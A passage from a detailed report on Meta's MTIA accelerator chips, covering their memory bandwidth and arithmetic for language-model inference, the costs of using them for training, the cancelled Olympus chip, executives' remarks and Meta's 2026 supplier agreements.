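Parity with GPUs could still be a good result for Meta, because a chip that trains a model as fast as a GPU and costs less to buy and run saves money on every job. But Meta has not published a figure for MTIA 300 comparable to the 44% saving on MTIA 200, and "competitive" could mean a large saving or almost none.

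Meta has not said how many MTIA 300 chips it uses or what share of its recommendation training they handle. The larger of the two workloads that Bland and colleagues recorded ran on 256 chips, or 16 racks, while GEM trains on several thousand GPUs.

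## Generative AI inference on MTIA 400, 450 and 500

Meta plans to run language models and other generative AI on MTIA 400, 450 and 500, which read their memory 45 to 135 times as fast as MTIA 200. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that any of the three chips served users. Nearly all the published figures for them are specifications. The main measured result comes from the twelve MTIA 450 samples that Meta received in September.

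### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them together and use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. Prefill ends when the model generates the first token of the answer.

In the second phase, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to read essentially all the parameters again, and it uses each one for a single multiplication and addition.

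Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters, illustrates the difference. Processing a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 56 trillion operations, which MTIA 200 could do in 0.32 seconds at its peak speed. Generating one more token takes only 14 billion operations, or 0.08 milliseconds. But it also requires reading the 14 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters from LPDDR, which takes about 68 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 99.9% of the time.

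This is why Coburn and colleagues found that MTIA 200 missed Meta's limit of 60 milliseconds per token with this model. Prefill met its limit of 600 milliseconds for the first token. Decode probably actually took longer than 68 milliseconds per token, because even Meta's best code for a large layer used only a little over 95% of the memory bandwidth, which would give about 72 milliseconds.

Llama 3 8B had the same problem. Its prefill was acceptable, but the LPDDR memory slowed both main parts of each layer during decode. Reading the model's eight billion 16-bit parameters from that memory would take at least 78 milliseconds.

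Lower precision might have brought these models within the limit. With 8-bit parameters, Llama 2 7B takes up 7 gigabytes, which MTIA 200 could read in 34 milliseconds. Coburn and colleagues do not report testing this. Splitting the model between two chips would also halve the reading time, but MTIA 200 has no fast network for exchanging the results. Coburn and colleagues cite the lack of such a network, along with limited arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, as reasons why the chip is unsuitable for the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

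### The same calculation for the newer chips

The table repeats the calculation for Llama 2 7B with the memory bandwidths that Meta published in March 2026. It includes MTIA 300 for comparison, although Meta uses that chip to train recommendation models.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 14 GB | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 200 | 0.2 TB/s | 68 ms | 15 |
| MTIA 300 | 6.1 TB/s | 2.3 ms | 440 |
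| MTIA 400 | 9.2 TB/s | 1.5 ms | 660 |
| MTIA 450 | 18.4 TB/s | 0.76 ms | 1,300 |
| MTIA 500 | 27.6 TB/s | 0.51 ms | 2,000 |

All the chips with HBM would easily meet the 60-millisecond limit. But these figures are theoretical bounds for one small model and one user, and a real service differs in several ways.

MTIA 400 would serve many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for the whole batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic to generate one token for each would take about 0.5 milliseconds at peak speed, compared with 1.5 milliseconds to read the parameters. The arithmetic would take longer than the reading only above about 330 users.

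But each user also adds data to read. To write a token, the model uses information about every earlier token in the conversation. Recomputing it each time would be very slow, so the chip stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. For Llama 2 7B, this key-value cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. Batching does not reduce the amount of cache data the chip must read, because every user has a separate conversation.

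For 100 such users, MTIA 400 would have to read about 210 gigabytes of stored context for each round of tokens, plus the 14 gigabytes of parameters. That would take about 24 milliseconds, so each user would get 41 tokens a second, and the chip would produce 4,100 in total. If it didn't have to read the stored context, the total would be about 66,000. MTIA 450 would need 12 milliseconds per round and MTIA 500 about 8. Newer models store less for each token (Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much), but users' conversations and documents have become longer.

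Many models are also too large for one chip. At 16 bits, the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes. If Meta split it evenly across eight MTIA 400 chips, each would read its share in about 11 milliseconds. With 72 chips, reading would take 1.2 milliseconds, but the chips would typically have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 126 layers, or 252 times in total. The fastest small exchanges on MTIA 300 took just under 6 microseconds. At that speed, the 252 exchanges would take 1.5 milliseconds, longer than the reading.

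Generative inference needs messages between chips to start quickly, as well as a large network capacity. Meta (2026) expects these messages to become smaller and more frequent as models reason for longer, act as agents and handle longer contexts. The newer chips keep MTIA 300's message engines, which handle communication separately from the arithmetic. Meta's software can also run prefill and decode on different chips, through a plugin for the serving program vLLM.

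### The specifications in March and August

Meta published the following specifications in March 2026, and Zuhair reproduced them in *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*. Arithmetic speeds are peak values in quadrillions of operations per second. Network speeds are per chip in one direction.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module power (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
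| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| 16-bit speed | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 8-bit speed | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 4-bit (MX4) speed | None listed | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Chips in a scale-up domain | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up network (TB/s) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scale-out network (GB/s) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

According to ServeTheHome, Meta's presentation at Hot Chips in August gave the same 4-bit speed, scale-up network and group of 72 chips for MTIA 400, but a memory bandwidth of 9.4 terabytes a second instead of 9.2. The chip has eight stacks of HBM3E memory, each with 1,024 data connections. At 9.0 gigabits a second per connection, the total is 9.2 terabytes a second, and at 9.2 gigabits it is 9.4. Meta may have raised the memory speed after testing the chip, but it has not explained the change. The 2% difference hardly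 affects the estimates above.

The August presentation also showed that MTIA 400 has a separate chiplet for the host connection, which Meta had mentioned in March only for MTIA 500. According to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*, this chiplet contains the PCIe controllers and the processor that controls the whole accelerator. The two networking chiplets together have twelve connections of 100 gigabytes a second each, which provide the full 1.2 terabytes a second of the scale-up network. Traffic to other racks leaves through the PCIe switch. MTIA 300, by contrast, has to divide its twelve connections between the scale-up network and traffic to other racks.

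The March table lists MTIA 500 in groups of 72 chips. ServeTheHome's account of the August talk suggests that the chip will be part of a move to larger groups, but Meta has not published a new group size.

### MTIA 400: larger groups and 4-bit arithmetic

Meta adapted MTIA 300 for generative AI mainly by increasing arithmetic throughput and connecting more chips at full speed. MTIA 400 has five times the 16-bit throughput of MTIA 300 but only 1.5 times the memory bandwidth.

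The second compute chiplet explains only part of the increase in speed. According to ServeTheHome, each compute chiplet has a grid of 48 processing elements, plus a row of spares. Two chiplets have 96 working elements, compared with 72 in MTIA 300. Each element must therefore do about 3.75 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as one in MTIA 300, and Meta fitted more multiplication circuits into each to achieve this.

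The larger scale-up domain gives big models more memory at full network speed. A rack of 72 MTIA 400 chips has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, compared with 3.5 terabytes for 16 MTIA 300 chips. The larger domain also suits mixture of experts, a design many recent language models use.

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network consists of a few large dense layers that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses one or a few of them for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

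In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, the router sends each token to one of 128 experts. This saves a lot of arithmetic but makes batching harder. If a chip served 64 users by itself, there would be only one token for every two experts on average, so the chip would often have to read an entire expert from memory to process a single token.

The solution is to spread the experts across many chips and pool the chips' users. If each of 64 chips holds two experts and serves 64 users, the group generates 4,096 tokens per round, an average of 32 per expert. The chips must send each token's data to the right expert and return the result, using the same AllToAll exchange they use to train recommendation models.

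Those 64 chips fit in one MTIA 400 rack, where each can send 1.2 terabytes a second. At 16 chips per rack, they would fill four racks, and if the router used all the experts equally, three-quarters of the data would travel over the slower network between racks. Keeping this traffic inside one rack is probably why Meta could halve the bandwidth between racks in the newer chips.

A rack has 18 trays with four chips each. It can use a liquid cooling system that releases heat into the air, so Meta can install it in older data centres without a supply of cooling liquid.

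MTIA 400 was also the first MTIA chip with hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Arithmetic in MX4, a 4-bit format, runs four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and the parameters take up much less memory. In standard MX4, 32 values share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each value takes up an average of 4.25 bits. Llama 2 7B would shrink from 14 gigabytes to about 3.7, and MTIA 400 could read it in 0.4 milliseconds instead of 1.5. The largest Llama 3 model would shrink to about 215 gigabytes and fit on one chip, with some room left for stored context.

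The drawback is coarse rounding. A standard 4-bit value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, multiplied by the shared factor. If a parameter is five times the factor, the chip has to store it as four or six times the factor, a 20% error. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of parameters, so many language models tolerate them well, but this depends on the model and on how engineers convert it. Meta says that MTIA 400 supports "enhanced versions" of MX8 and MX4, but has not published accuracy results for language models that use them.

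### MTIA 450: faster decode

Meta focused on memory in MTIA 450. The chip has twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400, while its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are only 17% higher, about the same as the increase in power. Memory bandwidth per watt was roughly the same in MTIA 300 and MTIA 400, and is about 70% higher in MTIA 450.

The MTIA 450 has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the MTIA 400, so it cannot hold the stored context of more users, but it can generate tokens for the same users up to twice as fast. In the earlier example with 100 users, each would get about 82 tokens a second instead of 41.

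Meta also raised the 4-bit speed by 75% to accelerate the feed-forward networks in mixture-of-experts models. Decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth, but when an expert receives tokens from very many users, it uses each parameter often enough that arithmetic becomes the slower part. Batching does not help attention in the same way, because the chip has to read a different stored context for each user, so attention can still be limited by bandwidth in the same decode step. The extra 4-bit speed also shortens prefill for models that tolerate that precision.

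Another change addresses calculations that matrix units cannot do, such as softmax, which turns attention's relevance scores into proportions. Softmax calculates an exponential for each score, then divides each result by their total. For a 4,000-token prompt, Llama 2 7B calculates about 8 billion scores. When chip designers speed up only the matrix units, softmax takes a growing share of the time.

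Meta's engineers had already faced this problem on MTIA 200, whose matrix units do 32 times as many operations a second as its units for other functions. Coburn and colleagues describe softmax as especially difficult to run efficiently because it has five steps. Engineers had to divide these steps among several parts of each processing element and time them so that no part had to wait.

Most language models now run attention with FlashAttention, which processes the scores in small blocks and keeps a running total for the softmax, so the chip never has to write the full table of scores to main memory. This greatly reduces memory traffic, but the chip still has to calculate the exponentials and correct the running totals as new blocks arrive. Meta says MTIA 450 has hardware that relieves bottlenecks in both softmax and FlashAttention, but it has not described the circuits or reported how much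 time they save.

MTIA 450 can also combine different low-precision formats in one calculation without converting them in software. Such conversions reduced the benefit of 8-bit arithmetic on MTIA 200. The chip also supports number formats that Meta designed. Meta says these increase speed while preserving model quality, but has not published the evidence.

In March, Meta described MTIA 450's bandwidth as much higher than the leading commercial products then available. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* gives 7.37 terabytes a second for Google's Ironwood and 4.9 for Amazon's Trainium3. MTIA 450's bandwidth should be 2.5 times Ironwood's and 3.8 times Trainium3's. But both chips were announced in 2025, and MTIA 450 will not reach Meta's data centres until 2027, when it will also compete with newer designs.

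### MTIA 500: more bandwidth and more room

MTIA 500 has 50% more bandwidth than MTIA 450, 43% more arithmetic speed at every precision in the table, and 33% to 78% more memory. Meta gives the capacity as a range, which may mean that it plans two versions or had not chosen the memory by March.

The extra memory allows larger batches or longer conversations. After loading Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, an MTIA 450 has room for about 130 conversations of 4,000 tokens each. An MTIA 500 would have room for about 175 with 384 gigabytes, or nearly 240 with 512.

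With its memory full, the larger version would take about 19 milliseconds to read all of it once, compared with 14 for the smaller version and 16 for MTIA 450, so it would not necessarily generate text faster for each user. It would serve more people at a slightly lower speed, which could still be cheaper for a service like a chatbot, since both versions would be well within a 60-millisecond limit.

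### Is it 25 times more compute?

In its announcement, Meta reported a 25-fold increase in computing speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, based on dividing MTIA 500's 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second by MTIA 300's 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Meta noted the difference in precision in brackets, but The Decoder and Tom's Hardware repeated the figure without mentioning it.

At equal precision, the increase is about 8.3 times, from 0.6 to 5 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and from 1.2 to 10 at 8 bits. The remaining factor of three comes from MTIA 500 being faster at 4 bits than at 8. Only models that work well in MX4 can benefit from it.

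Decode speed depends more on the 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth than on either number. If a model also switched from 8-bit to 4-bit values, the chip would have to read about half as much data, and the two changes together could make decode up to nine times as fast. Each MTIA 500 module uses 2.1 times as much power as an MTIA 300 module, so 16-bit speed per watt rises about 3.9-fold and memory bandwidth per watt about 2.1-fold.

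### Recommendation models on MTIA 400

Meta designed MTIA 400 to keep running recommendation models, and the chip removes some of MTIA 200's main limits for them. The four chips in one tray have a total of 1.15 terabytes of HBM, which is just about enough for the embedding tables of a model as large as the Adaptive Ranking Model but would leave little space for anything else.

Larger tables can use what ServeTheHome calls the host embedding cache, which keeps only the most-used rows close to the accelerator. The name suggests that the complete tables stay in the host computer's memory and that the chip has to fetch the other rows over PCIe.

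Such a cache has to hold nearly every row the chip requests. MTIA 400 uses PCIe Gen6, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second over a full-width link, roughly a seventieth of the HBM's speed. If the chip read from one source at a time and 1% of the data came over the link, that 1% would take more than 40% of the reading time. Meta has not published a hit rate for this cache.

MTIA 400 can also collect 64 scattered values in one clock cycle, which may help HSTU, the model that treats a user's history as a sequence. HSTU adjusts its attention scores for the position and time of each event, so the chip has to collect many such values from small tables. On MTIA 200, engineers had to load these tables piece by piece into memory meant for another purpose.

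The gains from MTIA 200 to MTIA 400 will probably vary a lot between models. Main memory bandwidth increases far more than SRAM bandwidth, and the chip uses about 14 times as much power. Models that were limited by LPDDR bandwidth on MTIA 200 should benefit most. A small model that already ran well from MTIA 200's SRAM might do less work per watt on MTIA 400.

MTIA 400 also needs larger batches than MTIA 200 to reach its peak arithmetic speed. Its SRAM bandwidth, five times MTIA 200's, would be about 13.5 terabytes a second. At that rate, a dense layer with 16-bit parameters would need a batch of about 220, compared with 66 on MTIA 200. Late-stage ranking often has only about 100 candidates per user. Meta has published no measurements of recommendation models on MTIA 400, so it is unclear whether the chip will replace MTIA 200 or mainly take over models that have become too complex for the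 older chip.

### Which generative products will use the chips

Meta does not appear to have said that any named generative product runs on MTIA 400, 450 or 500. In its March announcement, Meta mentions AI assistants as one of the services on its platforms but does not say which chip runs them.

According to 杨, Meta vice-president Yee Jiun Song described the series in September as the company's main chips for general inference, as opposed to services that need extremely fast answers. Some chipmakers, such as Groq and Cerebras, pursue the market for those services by storing the whole model in SRAM. This takes a lot of silicon, since a 14-gigabyte model would fill the SRAM of 55 MTIA 200 chips. HBM is slower but holds far more, so it suits a chatbot with many users better than a service that must answer one user as fast as possible.

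Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models, is telling the chip designers what its future models will need. Meta therefore probably intends to run its own leading models on these chips. Abdullahi reports that engineers also ran models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on the first MTIA 450 samples. Anyone can download many of those companies' models, which makes them convenient for testing, so these tests are weak evidence about Meta's products.

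### Deployment by December 2026

MTIA 400 may have entered production in September 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation. The evidence is an internal memo that Paul, Cherney and Nellis saw in July and reported in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*. According to the memo, Meta planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris in September. Testing had taken only six weeks and found no major problems. Meta declined to comment.

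Paul and colleagues do not give Iris's official name. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* identifies it as MTIA 400. Process of elimination supports this, because Iris was one of the four chips announced in March, MTIA 300 was already in use, and the other two are Arke (MTIA 450) and Astrid (MTIA 500).

Making and packaging an advanced chip usually takes several months, and Meta then has to install it in servers and racks. If production started in September, MTIA 400 is unlikely to reach data centres in large numbers before early 2027. That would still fall within the period Meta announced in March, but MTIA 450 is due in the first half of 2027, so MTIA 400 could be Meta's best inference chip for only a few months. Meta describes MTIA 400's raw performance as competitive with leading commercial products, but has published no benchmark to support this.

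The first MTIA 450 samples performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations and ran complete models almost immediately. This is good evidence that the design works, and Song said the tests had revealed no obvious flaws. Meta has published neither the simulations nor the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the chip is. Song also said that the chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was shipping at the time, but gave no figures. In September, the manufacturer, TSMC, was still increasing its output.

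In mid-September, the design of MTIA 500 was about a month from completion, and there has been no public confirmation that Meta finished it. All the figures for the chip are therefore design targets. Meta expects it in data centres by the end of 2027 and plans to deploy it more widely than MTIA 450.

杨 reports that Meta has also committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips in the 12 months from September 2026. A gigawatt could power at most about 710,000 MTIA 450 modules, and considerably fewer after accounting for host computers, networks and cooling. Meta has not broken down the total by chip generation, so some of it may go to chips for recommendation. Song expected deployment to accelerate after that, unless the AI market or demand collapsed.

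## Susan Li's remarks and the training of generative models

Meta's plans for MTIA up to 2027 concentrate on inference. At a Morgan Stanley technology conference on 4 March 2026, a week before Meta announced the four chips, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that custom silicon had started with ranking and recommendation, where Meta had deployed it "at the most scale". But she added that "we expect and are hopeful" that its use would expand over time, "including eventually to training AI models". Her remarks appear in The Star's *Meta plans to develop custom chips to train its AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

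Headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) sounded firmer than Li's remarks. In the quoted remarks, she named no chip and gave no date. She said that Meta picks the best chip for each use according to its current needs, and that custom silicon is "a big part of that". Platform Aeronaut's *META Morgan Stanley TMT 2026* (2026) records that her interviewer opened with the usual warning to investors that such statements are uncertain and that Meta had no obligation to update them.

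### What "training AI models" could mean

Recommendation models are AI models too, and Li had used similar words for them before. In January 2025 she told investors that Meta hoped to extend MTIA the following year to "some of our core AI training workloads", and over time to some generative uses. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* also quotes her as saying this training would be for ranking and recommendation. Meta met that goal on schedule with MTIA 300.

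Li probably meant generative models in March 2026, because "eventually" would be an odd word for something Meta's chips already did. But she may have meant training in general, with recommendation as the first step. Chip companies also use "training" this broadly. AMD writes that its MI350 chips extended its work with Meta "into AI training", and gives recommendation and ranking models as examples.

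In its announcement a week later, Meta described recommendation training, but not the training of generative models, as current work. Meta described its overall strategy as having "an inference-first focus".

### What a training step adds

Inference needs only the forward pass, which makes a prediction. Training adds the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

In the forward pass, a dense layer multiplies its input, x, by a matrix of parameters, W. The backward pass starts from a list of numbers, e, that describes how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs. The chip multiplies e by the transpose of W to get the corresponding list for the previous layer, and multiplies e by x to get the gradient for every parameter in W. Each of the three multiplications takes two operations per parameter for each token, so training takes about six, compared with two for the forward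 pass alone.

The chip also has to store x until the backward pass reaches that layer, whereas in inference it can discard most intermediate results immediately. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, and each passes 16,384 numbers per token to the next. At 16 bits per number, the inputs to those layers alone take up about 4 megabytes per token. Each layer also produces many other intermediate results, which engineers often discard and recompute during the backward pass. This saves memory but can add about a third to the arithmetic.

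Next, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. Most large language models use one called Adam, or something close to it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v. With common settings, a new gradient g changes them as follows:

- m becomes 0.9m + 0.1g
- v becomes 0.999v + 0.001g²

Apart from some small corrections, the parameter then moves by an amount proportional to m/√v. It moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign, but hardly moves if they alternate between positive and negative, because they then cancel out in m but not in v.

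These updates need higher precision than inference does. The most common 16-bit format for training, bfloat16, has no value between 1 and about 1.008. If a parameter equals 1 and each step should add 0.001, every result rounds back to 1, so after a thousand steps the parameter is still 1 instead of 2. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the parameters while doing the large multiplications in 16 bits.

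The usual memory estimate for this method is 16 bytes per parameter:

| Stored value | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameter for the multiplications | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 |
| Adam's average gradient (m) | 4 |
| Adam's average squared gradient (v) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Inference needs only 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, and fewer at lower precision. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would take about 6.5 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, and so would need the memory of 23 MTIA 400 chips. For inference at 16 bits, the model's parameters fit on three chips.

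A rack of 72 MTIA 400 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory, which is enough to train such a model. But Meta trained this model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. No single rack could do that in a reasonable time, and Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### The GPUs that trained Muse

Meta also trained its current generative models, the Muse family, on Nvidia GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes the Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, on a site that was a conventional data centre running web traffic two years earlier. Meta used the completed first phase of the cluster to train the Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta is expanding it to about a million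 GPUs.

Prometheus uses two Nvidia GPU platforms, and a third, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin, is due soon. The first, which Meta calls Catalina, uses Nvidia's GB200 and joins 72 GPUs across two racks into one scale-up domain. Each GPU has two 400-gigabit network cards for traffic outside that domain, with a combined bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second.

Running so many chips as one machine makes reliability matter much more than in inference. If a server fails during inference, the requests it was handling are affected, and other servers can take over. In training, every chip needs the others' gradients, so a fault in one server can stop the whole job. The chips must then reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

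During the training of Muse Wonder, Meta's GPUs ran for an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 4.7 hours, and a job on 100,000 GPUs about every 28 minutes. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or about 32 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

Even so, Lee and colleagues report that "goodput", the share of a job's time that is productive, was above 85% in pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of data. It was above 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results.

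MTIA has no comparable public record. Meta published communication data for two recommendation training jobs, the larger of which ran on 256 MTIA 300 chips. At the same rate of interruptions per chip as Muse Wonder, a job of that size would stop about once every eight days. Engineers could tolerate faults in a job that small that would make a run on 100,000 chips almost impossible, so success with recommendation models is limited evidence that MTIA is ready for a run like Muse Wonder's.

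### MTIA 400 as a training chip

MTIA 400's specifications compare well with the GB200's. In the table, the figures for the GB200's memory, arithmetic and fastest network come from Nvidia's specifications. Network speeds are for one direction.

| | MTIA 400 | Nvidia GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 186 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 3 quadrillion | 2.5 quadrillion |
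| Chips in a scale-up domain | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up network | 1.2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Scale-out network | 100 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is typical for language models, 16,384 MTIA 400 chips could do the arithmetic needed to train the largest Llama 3 model in about 22 days. The same number of MTIA 300 chips would need about 112 days, which makes MTIA 300 a poor choice for training large language models.

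MTIA 400's scale-out network is half as fast as MTIA 300's, but it would probably be fast enough for a model like Llama 3. If each rack of 72 chips holds a full copy of the model, each chip stores about 11 gigabytes of gradients. To add up the gradients across all the racks, each chip sends about twice that amount, which takes a little over 0.2 seconds. If 228 racks share a batch of 16 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 2 seconds. The chips can do much of the exchange during the backward pass, so the network would cause little delay.

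Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are harder to train this way. Llama 4 Maverick has about as many total parameters as the largest Llama 3 model, so exchanging the gradients would take about as long. But it uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so the arithmetic would take less than 0.1 seconds and the chips would spend most of the step waiting for the network. With this batch size and layout, adding racks beyond about 85 would barely speed up training. A GB200 cluster has the same scale-out speed, so it would have much the same limit. Engineers can use larger batches or divide the model differently, but both have drawbacks.

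MTIA 400 has one feature that Meta added specifically for training, although ServeTheHome describes the chip as a return to inference after MTIA 300. The feature is an 8-bit number format in which each 16-by-16 block of values shares a scaling factor. In standard MX formats, 32 values in a line share a factor. This works well in the forward pass, when the chip adds up products along the rows of the weight matrix W. The backward pass uses the transposed matrix and adds along the columns, where neighbouring values can have different factors. With the standard formats, the chip would therefore have to convert the parameters again or keep a second copy.

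A square block avoids the problem because it keeps the same factor when the chip transposes the matrix. This is probably why Meta chose it, although it makes rounding less precise. One unusually large value raises the factor for the 255 other values in its block, compared with 31 in a block of 32.

MTIA 400 is twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit. The memory saving is much smaller, because the master copy and Adam's two averages account for 12 of the 16 bytes and would normally stay at 32 bits. Support for 8-bit arithmetic doesn't prove that Meta intends to train language models on the chip, because Meta also designed it for recommendation models.

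The specifications suggest that MTIA 400 could train a large generative model. Doing so reliably for weeks, at a reasonable share of its peak speed, would depend on software and testing that Meta has not described. The chip is also late to compete with the GB200, which Meta has already used to train Muse models and will soon run alongside Vera Rubin in Prometheus.

### Olympus and the cost of a chip for both jobs

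According to a news report about the March announcement carried by LexisNexis, Meta has had some success with inference chips but "has struggled" with its long-standing ambition to make a chip that could train generative models. In the same report, Yee Jiun Song said Meta was currently focused on the surge in demand for inference.

According to 杨, Meta had been planning a chip called Olympus for both training and inference, due in 2028 or 2029. In September, Song said that Meta had cancelled it to concentrate on inference, and that cost was one of the main reasons. He said that if a chip that did both jobs cost about 30% more, that would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) puts Meta's goal at 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027.

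It is unclear whether Li had Olympus in mind in March. Its planned date would fit her use of "eventually", but 杨 does not say when Meta cancelled it.

Meta would pay the extra 30% on every chip, including those used only for inference. Suppose an inference chip costs 1 unit, a combined chip costs 1.3, and a GPU that can do as much training as the combined chip costs p. If Meta needs r times as many chips for inference as for training, the combined chip is cheaper overall only if p is more than 1.3 + 0.3r. With equal amounts of training and inference, the GPU would have to cost more than 1.6 units. With three times as much inference as training, it would have to cost more than 2.2, and with nine times as much, more than 4.

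By this measure, the combined chip would not have been an obviously bad idea if Meta needed equal amounts of inference and training. MTIA 200 saves 44% on recommendation inference, so GPUs cost about 1.8 times as much for that work. If the same ratio held for generative training, a combined chip would be cheaper as long as Meta needed less than about 1.7 times as much inference as training. But nobody knows whether the ratio would hold, and the calculation leaves out the cost of designing the chip and the risk that it would not work well.

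Meta could also limit the extra 30% to training by using a separate chip for it. But it would then have to spread the cost of another design over fewer chips, and engineers would have to maintain both.

Meta expects inference to grow much faster than training. On the third-quarter earnings call on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described training as a large fixed cost and said that a company with a leading model should take on as much high-margin inference as it can. The translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) also records him saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's Muse personal agent within a month and a half, and that Meta was building capacity for over a billion users in the next few years. He expected the agent to use computing power at least ten times as efficiently within a year. If each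 person used the agent as much as before, a hundred times as many users would still need ten times as much computing power after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Li's expectation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced that any MTIA chip has trained a generative model. Li set no deadline, so her hope could still be met, but it looks more distant than it did in March. Meta has cancelled the only chip it is known to have planned for training such models, and the next platform for its largest training cluster is also from Nvidia.

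Li gave other reasons for the chip programme on the second-quarter call in July. According to Meta's transcript, she said in her prepared remarks that custom silicon would provide "long-term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", without mentioning training. Inference chips alone could provide both benefits, since Meta can negotiate harder with suppliers if it needs fewer of their GPUs. Training would still be a valuable use for MTIA. Zuckerberg said on the same call that a substantial amount of Meta's computing went towards training models.

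MTIA could start with smaller jobs such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a particular task and can use far fewer chips than training a model from scratch. At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B needs 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one MTIA 400.

MTIA could also help train generative models through reinforcement learning, where much of the work is inference. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters. MTIA chips could generate the answers while GPUs did the backward pass, as long as Meta kept sending the updated parameters to the MTIA chips. For this work, the MTIA chips would not need most of the features that make a training chip expensive. Meta has not said that it plans to use MTIA for either job.

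杨 reports that after MTIA 500, Meta intends to focus on faster arithmetic and higher throughput, and may add optical connections. These changes could all help with training, but Meta has not presented the later chips as training chips. If Meta began a replacement for Olympus now and took the usual two years or so, the chip would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest. Before then, Meta could train large generative models on MTIA only with chips it designed mainly for other work.

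## How Meta divides work between MTIA and purchased chips

Meta still has to buy chips to train its largest generative models, and it also buys them for recommendation, even though MTIA already handles that work. In the newsroom article announcing the four new generations, Meta wrote that there is "no single chip that can meet all the demands" of its work. It therefore buys from several suppliers but keeps MTIA central to its plans.

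Meta's reasoning implies that it uses MTIA for work that is large, stable and well understood and buys chips for the rest, though it has not published a rule for dividing the work. The work has to be large because Meta must spread the cost of designing a chip over many copies. It has to be stable because a chip takes about two years to reach production. Engineers also need to understand the work well enough to know what they can leave out of the chip, such as HBM in MTIA 200. Burke (2026), in *Meta’s MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs*, gives a similar reason for using MTIA for inference and recommendation, which he considers more predictable and easier to optimise at scale.

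### The agreements of 2026

| Supplier | Size | Timing | Stated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD (Instinct GPUs) | Up to 6 gigawatts over five years, the first of them a firm commitment | Announced in February, with shipments from the second half of 2026 | Meta's "highest volume workloads", without names |
| Broadcom (MTIA) | More than 1 gigawatt in the first phase | Announced in April | Inference, recommendation and generative AI |
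| Google (TPUs) | No confirmed figure | In production by October | Serving AI models |
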